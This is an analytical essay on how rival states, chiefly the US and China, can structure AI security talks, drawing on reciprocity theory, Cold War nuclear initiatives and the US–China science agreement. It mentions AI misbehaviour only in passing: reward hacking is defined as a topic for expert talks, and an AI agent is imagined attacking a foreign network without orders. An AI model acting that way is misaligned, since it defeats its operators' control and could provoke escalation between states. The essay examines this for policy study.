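# Reciprocity, transparency, choice of forum and sequencing in bilateral and multilateral AI security initiatives

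## Confidence-building between rival states and the 2019 advice on AI

An AI security initiative is an organised effort by two or more states, from a single meeting to a binding agreement, to reduce the dangers of military or highly capable artificial intelligence. Rival states find such efforts hard because each must weigh the dangers of the technology against the chance that the other side will gain from the exchange. The United States and China nevertheless agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI. In December 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had published advice for such talks in a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. Its advice on structuring an initiative is to expect reciprocity, be open about goals, use multilateral forums when bilateral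 talks stall, and start with small, tractable issues.

### The security dilemma

States cannot know each other's intentions. A step that one government takes only to protect itself can look to a neighbour like preparation for an attack. If the neighbour responds in kind, both end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

Suppose two navies are each developing software that lets an uncrewed ship pick out and fire on targets. Both would like to test it for two years, because machine-learning systems that do well in the laboratory can fail badly when conditions change. But neither can see the other's test programme. If one navy suspects that the other will deploy after six months, it has a reason to cut its own testing short. Suppose it does, and deploys early. The rival's intelligence service notices, and the rival hurries too. Both fleets then operate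 unreliable weapons in the same waters, which neither side wanted.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe this mechanism in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They consider talk of an AI arms race overblown, because military spending on AI was still modest when they wrote, and refer instead to a "race to the bottom" on safety. Their historical parallels come from wartime. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. The pressure is probably weaker in peacetime, when Horowitz and Scharre see little disadvantage in taking longer over tests.

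### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that reduces uncertainty between states without limiting their weapons. The United Nations defines CBMs more broadly, as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build mutual trust. Ioana Puscas quotes this definition in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Horowitz and Scharre follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting CBMs into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Limits of the last kind may keep troops below a certain level of alert or out of a border strip, but they leave the arsenal unchanged.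 The term dates from the Helsinki conference of 1975, though Washington and Moscow had already set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972.

Arms control goes further than a confidence-building measure (CBM) because states forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons. Under arms control, the two navies would renounce uncrewed ships that choose their own targets. Under a CBM, they would keep the ships, but each would tell the other how it tests them or give notice before one enters disputed waters.

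The stronger remedy suits AI poorly because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the computer or the combustion engine than to a missile, and Horowitz and Scharre do not expect militaries to abstain from it. CBMs are also easier to negotiate. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in workshop proceedings with the same title as Puscas's study, point out that CBMs can involve fewer parties, are often voluntary, and can be changed or dropped as the technology develops. But a promise that a government can drop without consequence is weak evidence of what that government will do. CBMs also require some shared interest. Horowitz and Scharre find no clear shared interest among the United States, China and Russia in cyberspace, which has hindered attempts to build confidence there.

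### Official and unofficial talks

Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts such as academics and retired officers, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups. Before leaving for a US–China Track 2 meeting in Thailand, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that countries can have "open and candid discussions" in such talks that they might not manage officially (Vincent, 2024, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*).

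Participants in unofficial (Track 2) talks can speak candidly because none of them can commit a government. Horowitz and Scharre think this makes the talks low-risk but also limits their benefits. Ideas reach governments only if someone takes them there, as when an expert later takes office. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to make this process more direct through a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the work as deliberately discreet and says it would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Brookings (2026) later attributed the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Both accounts come from an organiser, and neither establishes that the unofficial talks brought about the official ones.

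### What Imbrie and Kania proposed

Imbrie and Kania wrote for American policymakers who had come to treat China and Russia as great-power competitors. They feared that military leaders were more enthusiastic about machine learning than aware of its failures, and would rush untested systems into service. One of their examples is Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead and navigate by itself. They looked for measures that would correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more visible to both sides, and guard against unintended escalation.

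One proposal is a set of shared standards for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating military AI. Gupta's (2020) *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, a digest for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of a system that has to tell military from civilian targets. A common test would let states compare how well their systems do this. They would also need to learn how each military weighs failing to fire on enemies against killing civilians, because two states can accept the same test and still disagree about which error is worse.

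Gupta also describes an exchange in which Americans and Chinese would translate and interpret selected writing from the other country, so that neither misreads what the other is doing. A bolder idea is to revive Open Skies for AI. The Open Skies Treaty allows member states to fly observation aircraft to collect data on one another's military activities. An AI version would be a mild form of monitoring that gives each country a more accurate picture of what the other's systems can and cannot do. The analogy is weak on the most important point, because a camera on an aircraft can record tanks and hangars, but Horowitz and Scharre note that an outside observer cannot inspect the programming of an autonomous weapon.

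In a shorter essay, also published by CSET, Imbrie and Kania arrange their measures in stages. The first stage is common definitions and greater openness about what shapes the design and use of military AI. Next come joint reviews of research and collaboration on narrow topics, such as standards for validating autonomous vehicles. Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings would discuss concrete technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the intended task. Discussion of testing could then move into security dialogues and eventually into meetings between militaries. Governments would open channels for sharing safety research only if the early steps worked. Their precedent is the American offer, during the Cold War, to share permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

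### The lessons for running an initiative

Gupta paraphrases the lessons, and the paraphrase does not always match Imbrie and Kania's essay. Gupta says they ask for a "firm expectation of reciprocity", but the essay recommends only seeking to maximise reciprocity and symmetry. On transparency, Gupta refers to openness about the goals and operation of an initiative, which differs from openness about what a state's weapons can do. On fora, Gupta's lesson is that multilateral settings can ease friction that bilateral sessions cannot overcome. Imbrie and Kania do not claim this, and recommend "ongoing dialogues, whether bilateral or multilateral". On sequencing, the two texts broadly agree that small, concrete issues build trust step by step and that larger ones can follow.

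Another lesson is that organisers should choose participants to fit the stage of the conversation instead of drawing on one standing list. Track 2 meetings should also become routine, with some measure of their results, and participants should keep officials informed. Imbrie and Kania complain in the essay that no single office in the US government appeared to track such meetings, so officials might not know which unofficial conversations were relevant to their own.

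Participants also need protection against espionage and unwanted technology transfer, including security for their own devices. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes leaks about how to build dangerous systems from leaks about how far a country or developer has progressed. A speaker who carefully avoids explaining how to build such a system can still reveal how advanced her country's programme is.

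Some of the advice conflicts. Imbrie and Kania want American participants to raise China's use of facial recognition against Uighurs, an issue that is neither small nor tractable. Gupta's answer is to divide the work, so that the other tracks take up subjects that officials avoid for the sake of other goals. The offer of permissive action links is hard to reconcile with a firm expectation of reciprocity, since a state might give a rival such a device to make itself safer and ask for nothing in return.

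These lessons are practitioners' advice, not tested findings. Imbrie and Kania did not compare initiatives that followed the advice with others that ignored it. Later guidance has a similar basis. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, draw on research about comparable past events, writing on Track 2 diplomacy and their own experience. Such experience deserves some weight, but people who run dialogues seldom see the ones that never started.

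### The cost that the authors concede

Imbrie and Kania accept that cooperation could backfire. Joint work on safety may prevent accidents between great powers, but it may also make machine learning more reliable, which could help a rival field its systems sooner and use them more effectively.

If a rival's generals would deploy unreliable weapons anyway, helping them with testing prevents accidents and speeds up deployment very little. The same help brings deployment forward if they are waiting until the weapons work. Imbrie and Kania leave open how much different militaries care about safety when they field weapons, so their brief is not enough to judge whether the bargain is a good one.

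Horowitz and Scharre meet the same difficulty over testing standards and suggest a partial remedy, which is for states to describe how their testing bureaucracy works but withhold the technical detail. Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful. They treat safety and performance as separate lines of research, so that states can share safety research and guard performance research. This is persuasive for a language model that refuses to explain bomb-making, because the refusal adds nothing to the model's power, but much less so for a targeting system, whose effectiveness depends largely on its reliability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reviews technical fields to find areas where the risks are lower, and identifies research on protocols and on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

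### Later lists of measures

Horowitz and Scharre cite the 2019 brief and develop the measures in more detail, discussing their benefits and drawbacks. They present the measures as preliminary ideas for study and do not advocate any one of them.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback that Horowitz and Scharre see |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about testing | Publish how they test military AI, without details of particular systems | Rivals learn to test better and field better weapons |
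| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for encounters between autonomous systems and rival forces | States may gain by breaking the rules, as with submarines in the First World War |
| Markings | Show a system's degree of autonomy by paint, lights or radio signals | Nothing forces the signal to be true, and "levels of autonomy" are murky |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain regions | The riskiest regions are those where states dispute the territory |
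| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out automatic triggers | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written principles for military AI | Disputes over detail may send states off to start rival processes |

The incidents agreement has one clear advantage. Other navies can watch how a drone behaves at sea even though they cannot read its code.

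OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop, reported by Shoker and colleagues, that extended confidence-building from weapons to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The participants listed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents on a model's uses, limits and test results), watermarks and other records of where content came from, joint exercises including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. Private companies build most of these models, so companies would have to carry out many of the measures. The participants could not agree on what counts as an "incident", and they noted that outsiders struggle to check system cards and that an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. A hotline call may also go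 unanswered, as in February 2023, when the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States.

Puscas consulted governments on confidence-building measures (CBMs), using a list of possible measures, a workshop and a survey of states. States with very different aims already supported CBMs in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement and others insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty. Türkiye wanted to start with CBMs and proceed step by step. The United Kingdom held that a treaty could not replace CBMs, but that CBMs did not rule out a treaty. A small first step may therefore win wide support because some governments expect it to lead to a treaty and others hope it will be enough.

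### Four claims that could be false

The four conditions are easy to accept as advice, but testing them against history requires restating them as claims about how states behave.

The reciprocity claim is that an initiative does better when each side expects something in return for what it gives, and holds back if it gets nothing. Evidence against this claim would be cases where a demand for equal returns stalled talks, while a one-sided first step got similar talks moving.

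Being open about what an initiative is for, what it excludes and how each side will use the information it receives should make a rival more likely to join and to stay. This claim would be wrong if governments discounted such declarations whatever they contained. Discreet talks, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, would not alone disprove it, because two parties can be open with each other without being open to the public.

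The third claim is that a multilateral forum gets two deadlocked states to an agreement they could not have reached alone. The adoption of a text by a larger body is not enough to show this, because the two states may continue their dispute there, or the text may be too general to resolve the disputed point.

The sequencing claim is that agreement on a small issue makes later agreement on a large one more likely. Small agreements followed by large ones would not prove this, because two states on good terms might have reached both in either order. The claim would be false if small agreements generally did not lead to larger ones, or if they took the place of larger ones.

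## How an expectation of reciprocity makes cooperation possible

A government has a reason to show restraint if it expects its rival to respond in kind. The strength of that reason depends on what each side could gain by cheating, and game theorists use two simple games to distinguish the main cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does, so only the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will.

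### Retaliation and the weight of the future

In a simple model of the two navies developing uncrewed ships, each chooses every year between testing a system fully and rushing it into service. If both test, each scores 3. If one rushes while the other tests, the one that rushes scores 5 and the other 0. If both rush, each scores 1. In a single year, a navy does better by rushing whatever the other does, scoring 5 instead of 3 if the other tests and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes. Both therefore rush and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested.

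Repetition changes the calculation. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a navy gives to next year's score relative to this year's. It falls if leaders are impatient, and also if they doubt that the arrangement will last. Suppose each navy will test until the other rushes, and will then rush for ever. A navy that keeps testing earns 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. A navy that rushes earns 5 once and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Testing is at least as good when

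3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), or w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Axelrod (2000) describes a milder strategy than permanent retaliation, tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It requires more patience to work, because a player who alternates between rushing and testing against it scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless w is at least 2/3. Axelrod calls the prospect of future rounds the "shadow of the future" and adds that the players must not know when the game will end. If both navies knew which year was the last, neither could punish cheating in that year, so both would cheat. Neither could then deter cheating in the year before by threatening to retaliate, so both would cheat in that year too, and so on back to the first year.

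A navy may also doubt that its rival will reciprocate at all. Suppose it assigns probability q to the rival testing until provoked, and the remaining probability to the rival always rushing. Testing in the first year is then worth the risk if q is at least (1 − w)/(3w − 1). This threshold is one half when w is 0.6 but only one in seven when w is 0.8, because many years of cooperation would outweigh one year's loss.

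### When doubt is the only obstacle

An assurance game may describe the two navies better than the prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants unreliable weapons at sea. In this game, each navy scores 4 if both test and 2 if both rush. If only one tests, it scores 0 and the other scores 3. Neither navy gains by rushing when its rival tests, because it would score 3 instead of 4.

Let p be the probability that the other navy will test. Testing is worth 4p on average, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Testing is at least as good as rushing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3. At 60 per cent confidence the navy expects 2.4 from testing and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes. At 70 per cent it expects 2.8 from testing and 2.7 from rushing, so it tests. Only the navy's expectation has changed between the two cases, while the technology, the budgets and the aims of both governments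 have stayed the same.

The expectation also tends to be self-fulfilling. Each navy has to guess what the other expects of it. If two peaceable navies each see a 60 per cent chance that the other will test, which is below the required 2/3, both will rush, and each will take the other's rush as confirmation that it was right. A costly signal, meaning an act that a party with hostile aims would be less willing to take, can raise the estimate. A smaller first step can lower the confidence required. If testing alone scored 1 instead of 0, the threshold would drop from 2/3 to 1/2.

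What two governments should do depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, a rival that trusts the first mover to cooperate has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has a reason to cheat even then, unless it expects the first mover to stop cooperating in response. Officials cannot observe the payoffs directly, and those within one government may disagree about them. An admiral who thinks the first fleet with autonomous ships will dominate the region sees a prisoner's dilemma, while an engineer who expects those ships to fail sees an assurance game.

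### Misread moves

Both calculations assume that each side sees correctly what the other did. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the prospects for cooperation depend partly on "recognition and control capabilities". A government has to recognise cheating and control the people and agencies that act in its name. AI makes both tasks harder, because an AI agent might attack a foreign network without orders, and other governments could mistake this failure of control for policy.

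Tit for tat copes badly with such mistakes. Suppose the two navies play it in the prisoner's dilemma and have both been testing for years, when one rushes by accident. The next year the victim retaliates by rushing, while the offender copies the victim's earlier behaviour and goes back to testing. They then swap roles every year, and only another mistake can end the cycle. That mistake is as likely to leave both navies rushing as to return both to testing.

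If errors are rare but keep occurring, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual testing, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual rushing. In each year of alternating retaliation, one navy gets 5 and the other 0, so each averages 2.5 over those years. Each navy's long-run average is therefore 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25, which is the same as if both chose by tossing a coin and well short of the 3 that mutual testing gives.

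The navies can repair most of the damage by each forgiving a hostile move one time in three and otherwise retaliating. A chain of retaliation then usually breaks within a few rounds, and the average score climbs back towards 3 as errors become rarer. A rival that always rushed against such a player would score 5 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of about 2.33, which is less than it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, one in three is also the most often that very patient players can forgive without making cheating profitable. Cheating once gains 2 points immediately, and a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points in the next round exactly cancels that gain.

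This kind of generosity still requires what Gupta, summarizing the 2019 brief, calls a firm expectation of reciprocity. The rival must expect a response to most hostile moves, though not to every one.

### Equal value now, or a balance over time

States seldom exchange identical moves in fixed rounds the way players do in simple repeated games. In their 1985 essay *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane start from three conditions found in such games: how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them and how many players there are. They add that governments, unlike those players, bargain over several linked issues at once and act on perceptions that may be wrong. They argue that whether reciprocity works depends on those links and on the institutions in which the bargaining takes place. An institution can help just by defining what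 counts as a breach, since a state will see retaliation as aggression if it thinks its own conduct was permitted.

In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), Keohane complains that scholars of trade, diplomacy and game theory use "reciprocity" to mean different things. He distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which each party answers a step with one of roughly equal value within a known time, from diffuse reciprocity, in which the parties expect more loosely that concessions will balance out over time and across issues.

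The United States has used both in its trade policy. Until the early 1920s, when it lowered a tariff for one country, it generally required a second country to offer something equivalent to get the same rate. It then began extending each cut to all its treaty partners and expecting them to do the same, so it no longer had to negotiate separately with each country over what a concession was worth.

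Specific reciprocity limits what a party can lose, since it can stop after one unanswered step. But the parties must agree on what each concession is worth, and a deal fails if no matching concession is available. Diffuse reciprocity allows more trades and tolerates delay, but it also gives a freeloader more time to benefit without giving anything back. Rivals have little shared sense of obligation, so they usually begin with specific reciprocity. Even then, a rival may meet only one of its two requirements, equal value and a known time. It may respond within days with something worth much less, or give something of equal value years later.

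### Osgood's graduated steps

Neither kind of reciprocity explains how two hostile states start cooperating. If both play tit for tat and both cheated last time, they will keep cheating forever. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

Under Osgood's plan, a government first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then takes a series of small unilateral steps, announcing each one in advance and carrying it out on schedule. It invites the rival to reciprocate but does not make any step conditional on a response. The steps should be easy for the rival to verify, and none may endanger the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The government continues for some time even if the rival does not respond, takes larger steps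 if the rival reciprocates, and resists firmly if the rival tries to take advantage.

A series of cooperative steps matters more than the first one. Suppose two navies playing tit for tat are both rushing. If one tests for a single year and then goes back to copying, its rival rushes that year and tests the next, and the two keep taking turns retaliating. If the first navy tests for two years in a row, the rival copies it in the second year, and both are cooperating again. The first navy scores 0 instead of 1 in the first year. Against a rival that never reciprocates, a government takes that loss every year until it gives up, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps to be small.

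### How three great powers behaved

Games show what reciprocity could do. *Three-Way Street* (1990), a statistical study by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, examines whether great powers practise it. The study uses three sets of events data on the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 into the late 1980s. Coders compile such data from news reports, scoring each reported act of one state towards another on a scale from armed attack to close cooperation. Totals for each period give six series, one for each state's behaviour towards each of the others, such as American behaviour towards China.

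Goldstein and Freeman then applied vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from the recent past of all six. In simplified form, the equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union is

US act now = constant + a × (past US acts) + b × (past Soviet acts towards the US) + (effects of the other four series) + error.

If a is large, Washington mostly repeats its own past behavior, which the study calls policy inertia. If b is positive, Washington responds in kind to Soviet cooperation and hostility. The remaining terms measure triangular effects, such as an American response to a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. Researchers using this method do not have to assume in advance who reacts to whom.

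Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated one another's behaviour, and concluded that this had been effective in drawing out cooperation. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced six cooperative initiatives, beginning with one by the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. Further statistical work on the three countries described their behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, in which they did not respond to one another symmetrically. A government that takes one friendly step may therefore get little back at first, because the rival's bureaucracy is still carrying out its earlier policy. This favours a sustained series of steps over a single gesture.

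The evidence is limited because newspapers report summits and threats better than quiet restraint, and because a change that affects two states at once, such as a shared fear of war, can make one appear to be responding to the other. Still, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applies the same method, with computer coding, to 12 pairs of states and other parties, and also reports widespread two-way reciprocity both before and after the end of the Cold War.

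### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the largest unilateral cut in nuclear weapons any American president had made. A month earlier, hardliners in Moscow had tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. American and Soviet negotiators had just finished START, a treaty on long-range weapons, after nine years, and Bush did not think there was time for another such negotiation. He ordered the American cuts on his own authority and called on the Soviet Union to match them.

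Gorbachev replied eight days later. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, this time mainly to long-range programmes. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, answered the next day. Together these statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range, launched from the ground | Destroy all artillery shells and missile warheads | Destroy all of these, and nuclear mines | Repeats the pledge and ends production |
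| Short-range, on ships and attack submarines | Remove all; destroy many and store the rest | Remove all; destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Air-defence warheads | No matching pledge | Move to central storage; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Bombs for short-range aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store all if the United States does too | Destroy half |
| Long-range forces | Bombers off alert, along with missiles due for retirement | Bombers and 503 missiles off alert | Further cuts to long-range programmes |

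Neither side signed anything or gave the other a right to inspect, but the withdrawals were quick. By May 1992 Russia had brought the short-range weapons back from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete.

This looks like Osgood's method. Bush acted first, made the cuts public and did not wait for a promise. He said he expected an answer, but he did not make the main withdrawals depend on one. That fits Imbrie and Kania's softer wording, to seek as much reciprocity as possible, better than it fits a rule of holding back until the other side reciprocates. Gorbachev's conditional offers were less successful. He proposed, on a basis of reciprocity, that both countries destroy all their short-range naval weapons and that both move their aircraft bombs into storage, but Washington accepted neither proposal. Gorbachev likewise did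 not take up Bush's proposal that both countries scrap land-based missiles with several warheads, which were the core of the Soviet force and a smaller part of the American one.

The circumstances were unusually favorable, however. Short-range missiles based in West Germany had lost most of their purpose when Germany united. Gorbachev wanted scattered warheads under guard almost as much as Bush did, so both may have cut weapons they would have cut anyway. The case shows that a one-sided step can start a rapid exchange, but it is weaker evidence that the step caused the rival's cuts.

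Disputes arose later over whether Russia had completed its cuts. Western estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 ran from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so outsiders could not calculate how many should remain after a cut of a third or a half. Russia told the 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had made the promised cuts to naval, air-defence and aircraft weapons and had nearly finished destroying the ground-launched ones. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the statements of 1991 and 1992 had been gestures of goodwill and created no obligations. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed the initiatives among the political commitments that Russia was violating. It also announced plans for a new American sea-launched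 nuclear cruise missile, a kind of weapon that Bush had taken off ships in 1991.

Informality made the exchange fast but left its terms open. A treaty would have defined the weapons, set a baseline and provided for verification, but it might well have come only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Reciprocity as a clause: the US–China science agreement

The United States and China wrote reciprocity into their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for American legislators, quotes the agreement's stated basis as "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit". Americans later complained that China was not reciprocating. China had reportedly withheld influenza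 strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

The agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, was extended twice for six months, and lapsed in August 2024. *Biden Govt Renews Science Cooperation Deal With China Despite Republican Objections* (Magzter) reports that it lapsed amid concern that China too often failed to respect intellectual property terms or reciprocate in exchanging data. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years. Before the text was public, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that the State Department was advertising "newly established and strengthened provisions on transparency and data reciprocity".

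Readers of the published text disagree about how strong those provisions are. Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, say that reciprocity has gone from an assumed norm to a requirement ("no reciprocity, no project"). Under this requirement, American researchers must receive guaranteed and documented access to Chinese laboratories, data and field sites, in proportion to what Chinese researchers receive in the United States.

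The wording quoted in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, is softer. Each party is to "use its best efforts" to let people and equipment in and out promptly and to provide access to places, institutions, data and materials, but those efforts could fail to secure entry or access. The article on exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, says only that neither side "should" impose them arbitrarily. An annex on data goes further and requires transparency and reciprocity, although CSIS expects it to be useful only if government agencies choose to use it. Simon and Wagner's stronger reading suits the contracts they would like universities and agencies to write, but it probably overstates what the two governments have promised.

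The enforcement terms are more concrete. According to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*, a breach triggers a dispute-resolution procedure, and a party can cancel a proposed project for "bad faith action". This limits retaliation, since a dispute over earthquake data can end one project without affecting work on influenza. Threatening to leave the agreement altogether would resemble the permanent retaliation of the first game.

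Reciprocal terms also have to mean the same thing to both parties. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, notes that the agreement makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese version uses a word for lower-ranking rules where the English has "regulations". The commentary warns that low-level Chinese rules could therefore undo the agreement's terms on who owns joint inventions. It calls the agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", but better than none.

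Simon and Wagner want to measure reciprocity. Agencies would count hours on instruments, days of fieldwork, the size of shared datasets and the time taken to issue visas, and would publish an index for each field. They recognize that a country could game the count with "performative access", for example by opening a laboratory that nobody needs, so annual reviews would also judge how useful the access was, and a persistent imbalance would trigger an automatic pause and renegotiation. The reviews would help, but an American and a Chinese reviewer may well disagree about what is useful. An automatic pause also leaves little room for forgiving an honest delay.

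The renewed agreement's chief limitation for AI is that it covers basic research between governments and excludes critical and emerging technologies. AI is on the White House science office's 2024 list of such technologies, reproduced in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026). Both governments accepted stricter reciprocity for tsunami warnings and air-quality data, where each gains from the other's measurements and neither gives away much.

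There is also little sign yet that the terms have revived cooperation. CSIS described work between the two governments in 2025 as still highly constrained, and blamed export controls and cuts to American research funding, among other things. Wagner and Simon still saw a stark decline in April 2026. The following month CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the relationship more favourably, as "more selective and layered". Because the two countries' scientists face so many other pressures, a low volume of exchange is weak evidence about the effect of the clause itself. A better test would be whether access became more equal in the projects that did go ahead.

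### When one side is ahead

Specific reciprocity requires steps of equal value, but negotiators find it easier to agree on steps of equal form, such as both sides pausing or both publishing. If one side is ahead, it can lose more than the other by taking the same step.

Suppose that in the first game one navy is ahead and loses an extra point each year from full testing, because its rival uses the time to catch up. Mutual testing is now worth 2 to the leader and still 3 to the follower. The weight that the leader must put on the future rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the leader loses 2 extra points, mutual testing is worth no more to it than mutual rushing, and it won't keep the agreement however patient it is. The follower's threshold hasn't changed, so it may sincerely believe that it has offered a fair exchange and that the leader is acting in bad faith.

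The science agreement had this difficulty from the start. Both countries could send students, but the Congressional Research Service compares about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 with a reported 469 American students in China. American officials had also identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised without benefit to the United States. Critics take such figures as proof of a one-sided bargain, but the host country also gains from foreign students, so student numbers alone do not settle the question. Simon and Wagner cite a US patent office analysis that found nearly one in five American patents in AI and biomedicine had a Chinese-born co-author.

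One remedy is to exchange different kinds of concessions. A leader in AI could share a method for testing systems, and the follower could in return give access to accident records or to a site that it normally keeps closed. The parties then have to agree on the relative value of the two concessions, and each has a motive to overstate the value of its own.

The alternative is diffuse reciprocity, in which the leader gives more now and expects repayment when positions change. In 1979 China lagged behind most developed countries in science, but CSIS now calls it a scientific peer from which Americans can learn. Under diffuse reciprocity, China should now be repaying decades of American openness. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that China sought to restrict American researchers further in certain areas as its own competence grew. Sceptics expect this to continue. Any leader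 that relies on diffuse reciprocity runs the same risk, because it asks a rising rival to repay when the rival needs it least. The leader therefore does better to tie its early concessions to particular returns, even small ones, than to rely on gratitude.

### Returning hostile acts

States reciprocate injuries as well as favours. In July 2020 the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, and within days China closed the American one in Chengdu. In the statistical studies, a state that answers hostility with hostility also counts as reciprocating. The Middle East study found reciprocity in nearly all of the pairs in sustained conflict, so reciprocity evidently does not bring peace by itself.

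The parties cannot give up retaliation, because in the prisoner's dilemma only the expectation of it deters cheating. The usual way to keep retaliation from continuing indefinitely is to make each response smaller than the injury that prompted it, and to respond only after the other side has had a chance to explain an accident. Osgood's combination of firm resistance and continued small initiatives has the same purpose.

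Governments can also confine retaliation to the issue on which a breach occurred. Quarrels over other issues then do less damage to AI talks, but negotiators can no longer trade concessions across issues, as diffuse reciprocity allows. When issues are linked, a dispute over chip controls can stop talks about accidents. A line for warning of accidents is the strongest candidate for exemption from retaliation, because both sides need it most when relations are worst. Rivals do not always grant such exemptions. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China retaliated by cancelling talks between military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea.

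## Openness about aims

A government can return a concession only if it knows what the other side wants from the exchange. Suppose one of the two navies invites the other to talks about collisions between uncrewed ships. To be open about its aims, the inviting navy would state its delegation's mandate, for instance that members may explore ideas but cannot commit their government. It would send an agenda and name the subjects it refuses to discuss, such as targeting software. It would also list the participants and their employers, and say who will read the notes and why.

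Each disclosure prevents a different misunderstanding. A visitor who does not know the mandate may mistake a passing suggestion for an offer and later see its withdrawal as bad faith. Guest and colleagues see a similar danger in unofficial talks, where trust suffers if a participant's employer acts against the views the participant expressed. They advise organisers to make clear how little influence some participants have. Naming the excluded subjects in advance lets a rival who objects to them decline the meeting rather than walk out. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, would leave export controls, for example, to the economic talks that already cover them.

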